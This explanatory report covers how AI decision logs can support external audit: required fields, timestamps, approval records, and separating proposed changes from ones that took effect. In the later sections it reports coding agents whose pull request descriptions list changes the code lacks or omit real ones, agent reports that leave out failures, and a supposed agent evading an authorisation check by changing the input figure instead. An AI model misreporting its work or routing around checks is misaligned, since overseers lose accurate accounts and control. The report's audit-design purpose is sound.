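# What makes AI decision logs usable for external audit and public accountability

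## What is an AI decision log, and who outside the operator uses it?

An AI decision log is an entry-by-entry record of what an AI system decided, did or changed. A bank's log might list the loan applications its system turned down, and a social media company's log might list the posts its system removed. For an AI agent, meaning a system built on a language model that can call software tools to carry out a task, the log might list the emails it sent and the database fields it overwrote. The organisation that runs the system (the operator) normally holds the log and uses it for tasks such as finding faults and handling complaints. People outside the organisation also have to judge the system, but they do so after the fact, and what they can establish depends heavily on records that somebody else wrote. An operator can go for years without noticing that its records are too thin for outsiders,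 because its own staff can fill a gap by asking the engineer who made the change, which outsiders usually can't do.

In an invented example, a public agency's AI agent lowers a household's monthly housing support from 620 to 480 euros on 3 March. The household, an auditor appointed to examine the agency, and a newspaper all ask what changed and why. Nobody disputes the new amount, which is on the bank statement, but the statement doesn't show whether the household's recorded income had changed, whether the agency had introduced a new rule or model, whether any official approved the cut, or whether the reason on file is the real one.

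### The log and the records around it

Several kinds of record, all loosely called "logs", could be relevant to the cut of 3 March. The decision log holds the entry for the cut itself, which gives the household, the reduction from 620 to 480 euros, the date, who authorised it and the stated reason. A system change log records changes to the AI system, such as a new model, a reworded prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives), an added tool or a different rule for counting income. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says a record of this kind should let an organisation reconstruct "what changed, when, and who authorized it". In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was live,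 which prompt templates it used and who had approved the release. According to the paper, that information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads in many current deployments.

The housing agency would have the same difficulty. If it loaded a new income rule on 1 March, the decision log would show only a cut and the system change log only the new rule. An outsider would need both logs, and some way of matching them, even to suspect that the rule led to the cut.

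A transcript is the full step-by-step record of one run of an agent, including its messages, tool calls and outputs. For the housing agent, it would show the agent opening the file, reading a payslip, calling a calculator and writing the new amount. That is far more than a log entry contains, and nobody will want most of it until something goes wrong. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness, the software that runs the agent and carries out the model's tool calls, also records what happened. When someone later disputes the run, "the auditor was not there and has only this record". Because the operator's own software usually produces the transcript, an outsider can't assume it is accurate, though it may well be.

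Neither debugging output nor the records kept by machine-learning tracking tools can substitute for a decision log. Programmers use debugging output, such as error messages, timings and retry counts, to find faults in their software. It might show that a database call on 3 March took 40 milliseconds but not which household the call concerned, because the programmer didn't need to know. Ojewale and colleagues make a similar complaint about the tracking tools that machine-learning teams use, which record datasets, code versions and training settings in detail but often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why.

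Documentation written before deployment doesn't record what a system did in use. A model card, for example, is a standard summary of a model's intended use, test results and known limits, typically as of its release. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) insists on recording what actually occurs when people use a system, because daily practice tends to drift from the specified workflow. The later *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues) distinguishes records *about* a system, such as specifications, risk assessments and training manuals, from records *from* a system, which describe how it functioned in use. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for agents, between a configuration, which can show what an agent could do, and the record of a run, which alone shows what it did.

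If the housing agency's manual requires a caseworker to confirm every reduction, the manual is good evidence of what the agency intended, but not that a caseworker confirmed this reduction. The auditor still needs the manual because it contains the rule to check the reduction against.

### Answering, having the evidence, and checking it

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, which are often conflated in ordinary talk. The goal is accountability, which the paper defines as an auditor's ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence and checking it. The paper's central claim is that no agent system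 can be accountable without auditability.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but much of the writing on algorithms has since borrowed his definition. Transparency alone falls short of accountability because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will scrutinise it. The possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates accountability from the "non-committal provision of information".

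By this standard, the housing agency could publish a flawless log of every cut and still not be accountable if nobody had the power to demand an explanation or correct a wrong cut. The two definitions also differ over who can be responsible. Nian and colleagues allow the responsible party to be a component of the system, such as a faulty tool. In Bovens's scheme, the actor is a person or an organisation that can face consequences. That is the sense that matters to the household, because an AI agent cannot face consequences such as losing a job. Finding the right person is already hard without AI. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders struggle to tell who contributed what. With an AI agent, the contributors would include the software vendor and whoever last edited the prompt.

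Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) carried these ideas into record-keeping for computer systems. It starts from traceability, a principle that was already appearing in policy documents on AI, and argues that this requires establishing how a system worked and also how it was created and for what purpose, so that the mechanical record connects to the goals of governance. Technical standards use the word more exactly. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a security control from NIST, the US standards agency, under which it must be possible to trace a security-relevant action to the entity on whose behalf the system takes it. In the example, that means tracing the figure of 480 euros to the agent, and then to the official or office whose authority the agent was using.

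Cobbe and colleagues based their model on English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Courts in this field generally examine whether the process behind a decision was proper, rather than whether the decision was right. They check whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, got the facts right, and did not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. Cobbe and colleagues call an automated process "reviewable" when its records allow this kind of examination at every stage, from the decision to buy the system to the consequences of each decision it makes.

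The approach lets a reviewer check a good deal without understanding the inside of the model. For example, a court can use a payslip to settle whether the income figure in the household's file was correct on 3 March. But the approach covers only process. An agency could follow every step of a proper procedure under a mean-spirited rule, and its records would show that it had followed the procedure.

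### Three kinds of outsider

Bovens counts at least five types of forum, from voters to professional bodies, and notes that they want different information and apply different criteria. For logs, it is more useful to group outsiders by access, because what they can check depends first on what they can see.

An appointed auditor sees more than any other outside user, because an agreement with the operator, or a mandate from a higher authority, lets the auditor read raw transcripts, personal files and internal approvals that the operator would never publish. To test whether every housing cut in March followed the rules, for example, the auditor needs all the log entries for March, plus records from elsewhere in the agency, such as the payment system, to compare them with.

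The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a policy paper that predates the adoption of the EU's AI Act, argues that an auditor's credibility depends on professionalism, independence and the degree of access to data. It also argues that a poor audit can shield the practices it should expose. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, but during the same period courts ruled against Google, and some of the rulings suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

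A regulator can often demand records that an operator would rather withhold, and the EU's AI Act is one of several laws that create logging duties. But a regulator oversees many operators and can rarely spend weeks learning each one's internal conventions. It therefore needs entries that it can compare across organisations and tie to a legal standard, and evidence strong enough to support a finding that the operator contests. Bovens notes that some public oversight bodies, including ombudsmen and many audit offices, can expose mismanagement and recommend changes but have to leave enforcement to parliament.

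The public has the least access, and its members want different things from a log. A newspaper investigating cuts to household support, for example, wants to know how many households lost it, since when, and whether the cuts began after a change to the system. Entries with the personal details removed would work well for this. A household that lost support wants to see its own entry, in language it can follow and early enough to appeal.

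Kroll observes in *Accountable Algorithms* that people affected by automated decisions can rarely see the full basis for them, and have little recourse if they suspect a mistake. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies. The request was refused on the ground that the system came from a third party and was protected intellectual property. Better logging would not have helped this applicant, because the obstacle was a right to withhold the information.

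Cobbe and colleagues ask that information be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the particular forum receiving it. They warn that indiscriminate recording and disclosure creates its own opacity and puts privacy at risk. Giving the newspaper the transcript that the auditor needs would expose the household's finances, and the household itself would probably get little from reading it. An operator that wants to serve all three audiences will likely need one underlying record and several ways of presenting it.

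### Supported, contradicted, undecidable

Outsiders use a log to test claims. Suppose the housing agency states that "a caseworker confirms every reduction". Zhao and colleagues first make such a claim precise enough to be proved false. Before anyone opens a record, the parties fix the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to test this way, but the agency's claim can be tested once it is rewritten: under the rules in force in March, a caseworker approved each reduction that the agent made that month before it took effect, as shown by the register of approvals, which the agent cannot write to.

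The auditor then gives the claim one of three verdicts. It is contradicted if the records establish even one genuine exception. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every reduction in March and each one conforms. Otherwise it is undecidable from the available records, and the auditor should name the missing record.

If the register is complete for the relevant period and holds no approval for this household's cut on 3 March, the agency's claim about March is contradicted, however many other cuts had approvals. If the register does hold an earlier approval for this household and this amount, this cut was in order. The claim about March still needs the same check on every other reduction, along with some reason to believe that none is missing from the list. If the agency lost that part of the register when it moved to new servers, the verdict on this cut is undecidable.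 Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the cut may have been approved and the record later lost. Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor report the loss separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

When an operator makes a claim about every case, supporting it takes much more evidence than contradicting it. An operator may find that unfair, but can make a narrower claim that is easier to test. Questions about a single action are simpler, though they too can be undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log's format leaves out a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from that log whether the system kept the rule, however many other events it contains. For example, a housing log with no field for the approver's name cannot show who approved the cut, even if it has a million entries.

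So far, the scheme rests on an argument and a worked example that Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching. They did not test the method, although *Record Sufficiency* (2026) already builds on it. By design, the verdicts concern only a stated policy, so a supported claim does not show that the cut was lawful or fair, or that the caseworker who clicked "approve" had understood the file.

Zhao and colleagues leave open who should get the benefit of the doubt when records are missing, which is the question that would matter most to the household. If the agency gets it, the agency is better off with a lost register than with a complete one that shows no approval. If the household gets it, every storage failure leads to a finding against the agency, even when the lost records would have shown nothing wrong.

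## What must an entry contain to show what changed and when?

Evidence can be missing because someone lost it, as with the register of approvals, or because the log never had a place for it. Suppose the housing agency's log holds this line for the cut of 3 March:

`2026-03-03 09:14 server-2 housing-agent update_support household=20931 OK`

NIST's general control for audit records, reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, requires a record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or objects involved. This entry includes something for each of these, but the household couldn't tell from it that its support had fallen, let alone from 620 to 480 euros, because an "update" could be a rise, a cut or a corrected typing error.

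Newer advice written for AI systems only partly fills the gap. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a trade-press guide for heads of security, adds the model version, the user's input, the data and tools that the model accessed, and its output. The output would probably include the new figure of 480, but nothing on the list would record the old figure of 620. The list also doesn't include an identifier for the entry.

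### A better entry

A usable entry for the same cut might look like this.

| Field | Content | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 4417 | That everyone is discussing the same event |
| Acting system | Housing agent, with its version | Which system made the change |
| Acting for | Benefits office, monthly review | Whose authority the agent used |
| Approval | Approval register, number 5512 | Whether a caseworker confirmed the cut |
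| Object changed | Household 20931, monthly housing support | What the agent changed |
| Value before | 620 euros a month | Whether support rose or fell |
| Value after | 480 euros a month | By how much |
| Full arguments | Basic pay 1,400 euros, overtime 700 euros, from payslip 88 | Whether the agent used the right facts |
| Rule applied | Income rule 7, in force from 1 March | Whether the amount follows from the rule |
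| Outcome | Payment system accepted the new amount | Whether the cut took effect |
| Time of decision | 2026-03-03 09:14:07 +01:00 | Which rule was in force |
| Time of effect | 2026-03-03 09:14:09 +01:00 | Whether approval came first |
| Time of writing | 2026-03-03 09:14:10 +01:00 | How soon the system made the record |

The arguments of an action are the values that the agent passes to a tool when calling it. Recording them lets an outsider redo the calculation. For example, income rule 7 might set support at 900 euros minus a fifth of income, and count overtime, which the previous rule ignored. If the log shows 1,400 euros of regular pay and 700 of overtime, the auditor subtracts a fifth of 2,100 from 900 and gets 480 euros. Under the previous rule, the auditor would subtract a fifth of 1,400 and get 620. The new treatment of overtime therefore accounts for the whole cut, so the household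 can challenge the rule instead of looking for a mistake in its payslip.

An entry without arguments would still have shown the auditor that a calculation took place, but not which values went into it. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned. They call such an action "covered" but not "recoverable". An entry also needs units. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug manufacturers, points out that the number 23 is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". In a housing log, 480 could be a monthly or a weekly amount.

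The "acting for" field is hard to fill when agents delegate tasks. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to another agent, which uses an outside component to fetch sensitive data. If the log records only the agent that made the final call, nobody can trace the request to its origin. Aegis, the software they give as an example of good practice, checks an agent's tool calls before they run and records each call's full arguments, output and time, but it doesn't capture the full chain of delegation behind the call.

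Clinical trials have a convention for identifying who or what made an entry. Under FDA guidance from October 2024, the originator of data can be a person, a computer system or a device. A glucose sensor that transmits readings automatically is the originator of those readings. If a parent enters data for a trial participant, the record should name the parent and explain why the participant didn't enter it. Under the same guidance, people should work only under their own usernames. An AI housing agent that logs in with a caseworker's credentials would break this convention, and the cut would be recorded under the name of someone who may never have seen the file.

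### Three times and several clocks

The three timestamps in the entry above are only seconds apart, but each serves a different purpose. The time of decision shows which rule applied, the time of effect shows whether a caseworker approved the cut before the household lost money, and the time of writing shows whether the system made the record on the spot or somebody filled it in afterwards. US drug manufacturers already have to document certain activities "at the time of performance". The FDA's clinical guidance similarly separates an event from its recording. When a wearable device sends its readings to a permanent database, the audit trail should include the date and time of the transfer as well as the time of the reading.

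A timestamp also needs a time zone. Suppose income rule 7 came into force at midnight, local time, on 1 March, and another household's entry reads "28 February, 23:30". If the server keeps local time, the previous rule applied, but if it keeps Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), an hour behind local time, the agency's clocks already read 00:30 on 1 March and the new rule applied. NIST's requirement, as given in CSF Tools' *03.03.07*, allows an organisation to use UTC, keep a fixed offset from UTC, or write the offset into each timestamp. Including the offset, as "+01:00" does above, is probably safest for outsiders, who often receive entries without their original context. It also shows which hour is meant when one occurs twice as the clocks go back in autumn.

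Even with the right time zone, no two computer clocks match exactly. They drift, and each machine periodically corrects its clock against a reference. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AU-8 Time Stamps* gives tens or hundreds of milliseconds as typical examples of how closely an organisation might synchronise them. Suppose every clock at the housing agency stays within 100 milliseconds of the true time. The payment system's clock and the approval register's could then differ by up to 200 milliseconds, if one is slow and the other fast. If the payment system stamps the cut 50 milliseconds before the register stamps the approval, the cut appears to have come first, but the timestamps can't establish that it did. They would establish the order if they were more than 200 milliseconds apart.

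Such a small uncertainty rarely matters when a caseworker reads a file and clicks a button, but it does when software components respond to one another within a few milliseconds, as an agent and an automatic approval check might.

Entries can also end up out of order even when their timestamps are precise. A busy machine may hold entries in memory and send them to the central log in batches, so an earlier event can appear below a later one. If a fast clock is set back, an event after the correction can receive an earlier timestamp than one before it. The FDA's guidance therefore recommends alerting system administrators to any discrepancy, allowing only them to change the date or time, and documenting each change.

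Two additions to an entry can show the order of events without relying on clocks. The first is a sequence number, which the machine assigns as each event occurs and which fixes the order of entries on that machine. The second is a citation of the records the entry depended on. For example, if the approval register issues a number only when a caseworker approves, an authentic entry citing approval 5512 must have been written after that approval, even if the timestamps suggest otherwise. Nian and colleagues note that a typical agent trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so the auditor has to infer the connection.

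If the time is missing, an outsider can often still narrow it down. Suppose entry 4417 has no time, but entries 4416 and 4418 on the same machine are timed 09:10 and 09:21 on 3 March. If the machine numbers events in order, the cut recorded in entry 4417 happened between those times. That is enough to show that income rule 7 was in force, but not whether a caseworker's approval at 09:15 came before the cut. An operator that reconstructs a time should give the interval and the evidence for it, and label it as a reconstruction, because a single exact time filled in months later would look like a clock reading.

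The order of agents' passages can sometimes be recovered from the text itself. Nian and colleagues report on a method that embeds faint statistical signals in the words each agent generates, so that an auditor with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the recovered sequence of passages scored between 0.912 and 0.949 on a measure of similarity to the true one. This sequence shows the order of passages in the final text, but not which agents contacted each other or when. The operator also has to turn the method on beforehand, and an operator who plans that far ahead could keep a proper log instead.

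### What one missing field does

The proof by Nian and colleagues that a missing field leaves a rule undecidable is short. It applies to rules that a machine can check, such as "a caseworker must approve every reduction". Call the rule π, and let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to decide it. Let $S_\pi$ be the steps that could supply evidence, which for this rule would include both the cut and the approval. For each step $s_i$, the log $\mathcal{L}$ preserves some set of fields, $\widehat{F}(s_i;\mathcal{L})$. The rule is decidable only if those sets, taken together, contain everything needed:

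$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s_i \in S_\pi} \widehat{F}(s_i;\mathcal{L})$$

If one required field is absent from every relevant step, the condition fails and the verdict is "undecidable". That is the entire proof, and the paper calls it "not a deep result". The result does little more than spell out what deciding a rule from a log involves, but it matters in practice because a field missing from the format is missing from every entry.

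Suppose the housing agency's log has every field in the table except the value before the change. The agency's rules require a caseworker to approve every reduction, a senior official to approve any reduction of more than a quarter, and the agency to send the household a letter after each reduction. An auditor can't use the log to check whether the 3 March cut followed these rules, because the log doesn't show that it was a reduction. The missing field wouldn't affect checks of rules that don't depend on the old amount, such as one limiting the agent to households due for review.

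The auditor could also find the old amount in the household's previous entry, where it is recorded as the value *after* that change. The theorem allows this, since a required field can come from any relevant step. But the method works only if the log contains every change to the household's support. If a caseworker changed the amount by hand in February using another program, the previous entry would give the wrong figure, and nothing in the log would reveal the error. Recording the values before and after each change avoids this problem. It also helps the auditor detect missing changes, because if the value before one change doesn't match the value after the previous one, something changed outside the log.

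The theorem can also mislead if the list of required fields includes any that the case at hand does not need. For example, the cut from 620 to 480 euros is about 23%, less than a quarter, so an auditor who knows both amounts can see that the rule on large reductions did not require a senior official, and does not need the official's name to check compliance. An extra field also cannot settle everything that people want to know. Nian and colleagues consider only rules with a mechanical test, which excludes the duty to consider a household's circumstances properly.

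Other records may still settle what can't be determined from the log. The household's bank statements would show 620 euros one month and 480 the next. An auditor could use them to check a single complaint, but could hardly collect statements from every household in the country. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can restore a field that is missing from the log and left no trace elsewhere.

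### An older model from drug regulation

Medicines regulators faced much of this problem long before AI agents existed. The US federal regulation 21 CFR 11.10(e), in force since 1997, requires companies that keep electronic records under FDA rules to use secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when people create, modify or delete records (eCFR, *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*). Companies must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the records, and the FDA may review and copy it.

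The American rule requires that "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." Suppose the housing agency discovers on 10 March that the household's overtime was 200 euros, not 700. Counted income falls to 1,600 euros, and the correct support is 580 euros. If the agency overwrites its entry of 3 March, the log will show a cut from 620 to 580, and the household could not use the log to prove that the agency ever set the amount at 480. Under the American rule, the agency would have to keep the mistake visible, for instance by adding an entry that changes 480 to 580.

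The regulation doesn't explicitly mention old and new values, but the FDA's 2024 guidance says that an audit trail must include the date and time, the person who made the change, the value before and after, and, where applicable, the reason for the change. According to the 2018 guidance, some laboratory software lets an analyst adjust the baseline of a chemical test and reprocess the data so that the peaks look smaller or larger. The audit trail for such a test should therefore include the settings used and the details of any reprocessing. Even if the company has good scientific grounds for invalidating a result, the original result stays in the full record for that batch of medicine.

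The regulation has gaps as a model for AI decision logs. An entry that follows it would preserve the change from 620 to 480 euros, but wouldn't have to identify the rule behind the new amount. The regulation is also enforced less strictly than it is written. The FDA has said since 2003 that it intends to use discretion in enforcing some of these requirements, including the one for audit trails, although companies must still meet any other rules that require the records. Buta, writing on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, considers the clause one of the most under-implemented in the field. He says many teams log who changed what, add a timestamp, and consider that enough.

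### What is worth recording

An operator could reasonably object that recording this much detail costs money and intrudes on people's privacy. Storing such entries takes little space, however. The entry in the table is roughly a kilobyte of text, so a million of them would take up about a gigabyte. Full transcripts, with every document an agent read, would take up much more. Recording doesn't have to slow the agent down much either. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call over 1,000 consecutive calls, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Some of the same researchers built Aegis, so an independent measurement would be welcome, but their figure would have to be far too low for the delay to matter.

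Privacy is the more serious concern. The good entry reveals what a household earns, and how much of it comes from overtime, to anybody who can open the log, including technical staff who don't need to know. Nian and colleagues respond that operators should record selectively, limit fields to what the rules require, and redact or encrypt the rest. They concede that they haven't established which of these techniques leave enough detail for an audit. Redaction in particular can remove details the auditor needs. If the agency blacks out the overtime figure, the auditor can't check how the agency reached 480 euros.

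A sensible way to choose fields is to start from the questions outsiders will need to answer. The agency would list each rule the agent has to follow and record the facts needed to check whether the agent followed it. It would find that the log needs the overtime figure but not the employer's name, and that the log can cite the payslip by number instead of including a copy, as long as the agency keeps the payslip. The FDA similarly says that an audit trail need not record every keystroke, but should capture deliberate acts, such as saving or submitting, and any edit to a completed field.

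Some questions arise only after the decisions have been logged. In June, a newspaper might ask whether single parents lost more than other households, which no rule had required anyone to test in March. Nian and colleagues offer a partial answer by treating the facts needed to reconstruct an action's outward effect as necessary whatever the rules are. The agency would then always record the household number, both amounts and the times, and add personal details only when a rule calls for them. An auditor with access to the agency's files could use the household numbers to find the single parents, if the files still show who lived in each household in March.

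## How can a log separate changes that were proposed from changes that took effect?

A log entry can have every field filled in and still mislead readers if it doesn't show whether the change took effect. "Household 20931, 620 to 480 euros" could describe a cut that the housing agent suggested, one that a caseworker refused, one that the payment system rejected because somebody else had the file open, or one that reached the household's bank account.

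Counting proposals as changes can distort totals badly. Public software projects give a rough idea of how badly. An AI coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes with a written description. The project's maintainers then either merge it into the code or close it without merging. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) counted 31,268 closed pull requests from agents, of which maintainers had merged 76.8%. Counting every proposal as a change would overstate the number of changes by about 30%. For human authors, whose merge rate was 82.8%, the overstatement would be about 21%.

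### Five states of a change

A change can pass through five states, and leaving any of them out of the log invites a particular mistake.

| State | Record for the housing cut | Mistake an outsider makes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent's request, with its full arguments | Can't compare what the agent asked for with what the caseworker approved |
| Approved or refused | The approval register | Takes a refused cut for an authorised one |
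| Attempted | The call to the payment system | Assumes that an approved cut went ahead, or misses failed tries |
| Confirmed | The payment system's own entry | Takes a request for a result |
| Reversed | A later entry that cites the original cut | Believes the household still receives 480 euros |

Not every change goes through all five states. For example, an agent with broad permissions may go straight from proposal to attempt. The log should have a separate entry for each state the change reaches, all with the same change number, because updating a single status field would hide an earlier refusal.

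*Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a log format that separates tool calls from their results in this way. The agent's request is one event, and the finished call is a second event with the result and the same identifier. Without the second event, an outsider knows only that the agent made the request. The second event records only the reply that reached the harness, and "accepted" might mean that the payment system had queued the cut for the end of the month.

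Better evidence comes from the system that the agent was trying to change. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding-agent sessions on the code-hosting site GitHub, links each session to its pull request, to later events on that pull request and to the automated run that carried out the session. These links let a researcher follow a developer's request to its outcome. The housing agency could add a similar link by recording the payment system's transaction number in entry 4417.

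### Blocked attempts and retries

A log should include blocked changes, even though they affected nobody, because they show what the agent tried to do. Suppose the agency logs only the changes that went through, and its log for March lists 300 cuts, all of them approved. The agent may never have tried to make an unapproved cut, or it may have tried 200 times and the payment system blocked it each time. The log would look the same in both cases, but in the second, only the payment system's block protects the households from unapproved cuts, and somebody could switch it off by accident.

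Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue for checking every tool call when the agent makes it, instead of trusting the agent for a whole session because it holds a valid credential. Each call is then only a proposal until it passes the check. An auditor can use the record of a refused call to see what the agent attempted and that the check was working. The record should include the call's arguments and the rule behind the refusal. It should also link to what the agent did next, because an agent that can't change an amount directly might change the income figure that determines it.

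Retries cause a different problem, because the same change can take effect twice. Suppose the payment system carries out the cut but its reply gets lost, so the agent sends the request again. Repeating "set support to 480 euros" does no harm, but repeating "reduce support by 140 euros" leaves the household with 340. A log that keeps only the last success would show one cut in both cases, and a log of attempts without results would show two. To tell the cases apart, an outsider needs one identifier for the request, a separate number for each attempt, and the amount in the payment system after each attempt.

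The reports that agents write for their users are a poor substitute for these entries. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions about failures, progress, risks and decisions in 37 coding tasks. It got 52.0% right using the agents' reports and 92.7% right using the full record. The questions came from the full record, which gives it an advantage, but the gap was still 36 percentage points on questions that two other models both judged relevant to a supervisor. In one task, the agent found that a password change could cause a server error when some users next opened the site on another device, but a reader of its progress reports could not have learned what triggered the error.

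### One claim and five sets of evidence

Zhao and colleagues constructed a teaching case in which the verdict on a single claim depends on which of these states were recorded and who holds the records. A firm's AI agent can read one folder of documents, summarise it and email documents to people. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email".

The firm's policy, P-7, defines this more exactly. Every email with an attachment that leaves the firm must match a grant, a permission naming the recipient and the attachment's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes). A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The agent logs what it sends, an authorisation server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs each delivery and independently computes the attachment's hash. The claim under test is that all such emails in March 2026 met P-7.

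| Evidence | What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A. Configuration only | The agent may email any address, and its settings include an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| B. Three matching logs | Approval at 10:02:11, the agent's entry at 10:02:14, delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and hash | This email met P-7 |
| C. A click but no grant | The agent's interface logged a confirmation and the gateway delivered the email, but the complete grant log has no grant for it | March claim contradicted |
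| D. A lost log | The agent's entry names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is gone | Undecidable for this email |
| E. A signed log with an email missing | The agent's log passes its integrity checks and lists three emails, while the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

State A resembles the housing agency's manual, which describes an approval step but doesn't show that anyone carried it out, and state D resembles the agency's lost register of approvals. Only the email in state B has matching records of its approval, sending and delivery.

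In State E, the agent's log is signed and appears unaltered, but the gateway delivered a fourth email that the log doesn't contain. The agent could have sent the email by a route that bypassed its log, the log could have dropped the entry, or a person could have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which happened, and so can't attribute the email to the agent. Zhao and colleagues also prove that an agent's log alone can never establish that the log is complete. A gateway that also recorded which program had connected to it could show who sent the fourth email.

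### Why a click is weaker than a grant

The email in state C went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log entry gives the recipient, the hash and a confirmation under the account of a user called Alvarez. The agent's own interface wrote that confirmation, so the evidence that Alvarez approved the email comes from the software under audit. The entry also doesn't show what was on the screen when Alvarez clicked. Alvarez might have been asked "Send the summary?" before the agent attached a confidential contract. If Alvarez had approved a grant for the summary's hash, the gateway would have computed a different hash for the contract, and the mismatch would be on record.

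The paper's proof of this point compares two possible histories. In one, Alvarez approved this recipient and this attachment. In the other, nobody did, but the interface logged a confirmation anyway. If only the agent's side recorded the approval, the auditor would have the same records in both histories and would have to give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second, so a sound method can't return it in either case. The same holds if an independent server records the approval but leaves out the recipient. For the housing agency, approval 5512 should include both household 20931 and the new amount of 480 euros, because an approval listing only the household would fit a cut of any size.

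The firm might object that its original statement was true because Alvarez obviously meant to send the email. Zhao and colleagues accept that Alvarez may have meant to. They conclude only that the email broke P-7, which exempts emails without attachments but requires much more than a click for all others. A firm that considers clicks sufficient could write a policy saying so, but outsiders could then check only that its interface had recorded them.

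A grant also doesn't prove that the person who approved it had read the attachment. If staff had to approve every email separately, many would probably start approving without looking, so P-7 lets one grant cover several documents for the same recipient. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the gateway check for a grant before it delivers anything. The email to the press address would then have been a blocked attempt instead of a violation discovered later.

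### When descriptions and code disagree

Pull requests allow a larger test of whether an agent's description matches its change, since the description and the code are both public. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, collected 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, including a curated set of 33,596 from more popular projects. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, took 23,247 closed pull requests from the curated set and gave each a score between 0 and 1:

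$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

Here $s_s$ measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of code changed, $s_f$ measures whether the kinds of file it mentions are the kinds that changed, and $s_t$ measures whether its wording fits the type of task. The 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 were counted as serious mismatches. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

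Two annotators classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions matched the code only partly or not at all, by type of mismatch. The most common, at 45.4%, was the "phantom change", where the description lists a change that the code doesn't contain. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes. Omissions are probably worse for an auditor, who can check the code for a change that was described but won't know to look for one that wasn't.

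The score is crude. Among 600 pull requests that the researchers labelled by hand, 74% of the ones it flagged were real mismatches, but it flagged only 55% of all the real mismatches. It also doesn't measure whether a bug fix works. The 1.7% is therefore closer to a rate of glaring mismatches than to a rate of false descriptions.

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the seriously mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. Much of that gap comes from Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests and had only eight of those 234 merged. Excluding Copilot, the merge rates calculated from the published figures are about 62% and 82%. Gong and colleagues still find an association after controlling for agent, task and size of change, so the effect is probably real, but for most agents it is much smaller than the overall gap.

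Some of the mismatches may also be unfinished drafts. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for pull requests with no code in them and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Such a description is a plan, and it misleads only if someone reads it as a record of work done. The 115 mismatched pull requests that maintainers merged, about 0.5% of the total, could mislead a later investigator most, because their descriptions are now in the project's history as accounts of what changed.

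People don't seem to describe their changes much better than agents do. Pham and Ghaleb found that agents' messages for individual commits (the saved steps within a pull request) matched the code slightly better than human ones, while human descriptions of whole pull requests were slightly closer to the commit messages. But they measured similarity of meaning, and a false description can be very similar to a true one.

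Their study also shows why a log should keep recording changes after the merge. Projects later removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had added, compared with 4.1% for human authors. The median time to removal was three days for agents' code and 34 days for humans' code. A removal doesn't necessarily correct a mistake, and agents did more work on tests and documentation, which change often. Still, a log that didn't record removals would list this code as present after it was gone.

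### Reports of finished work

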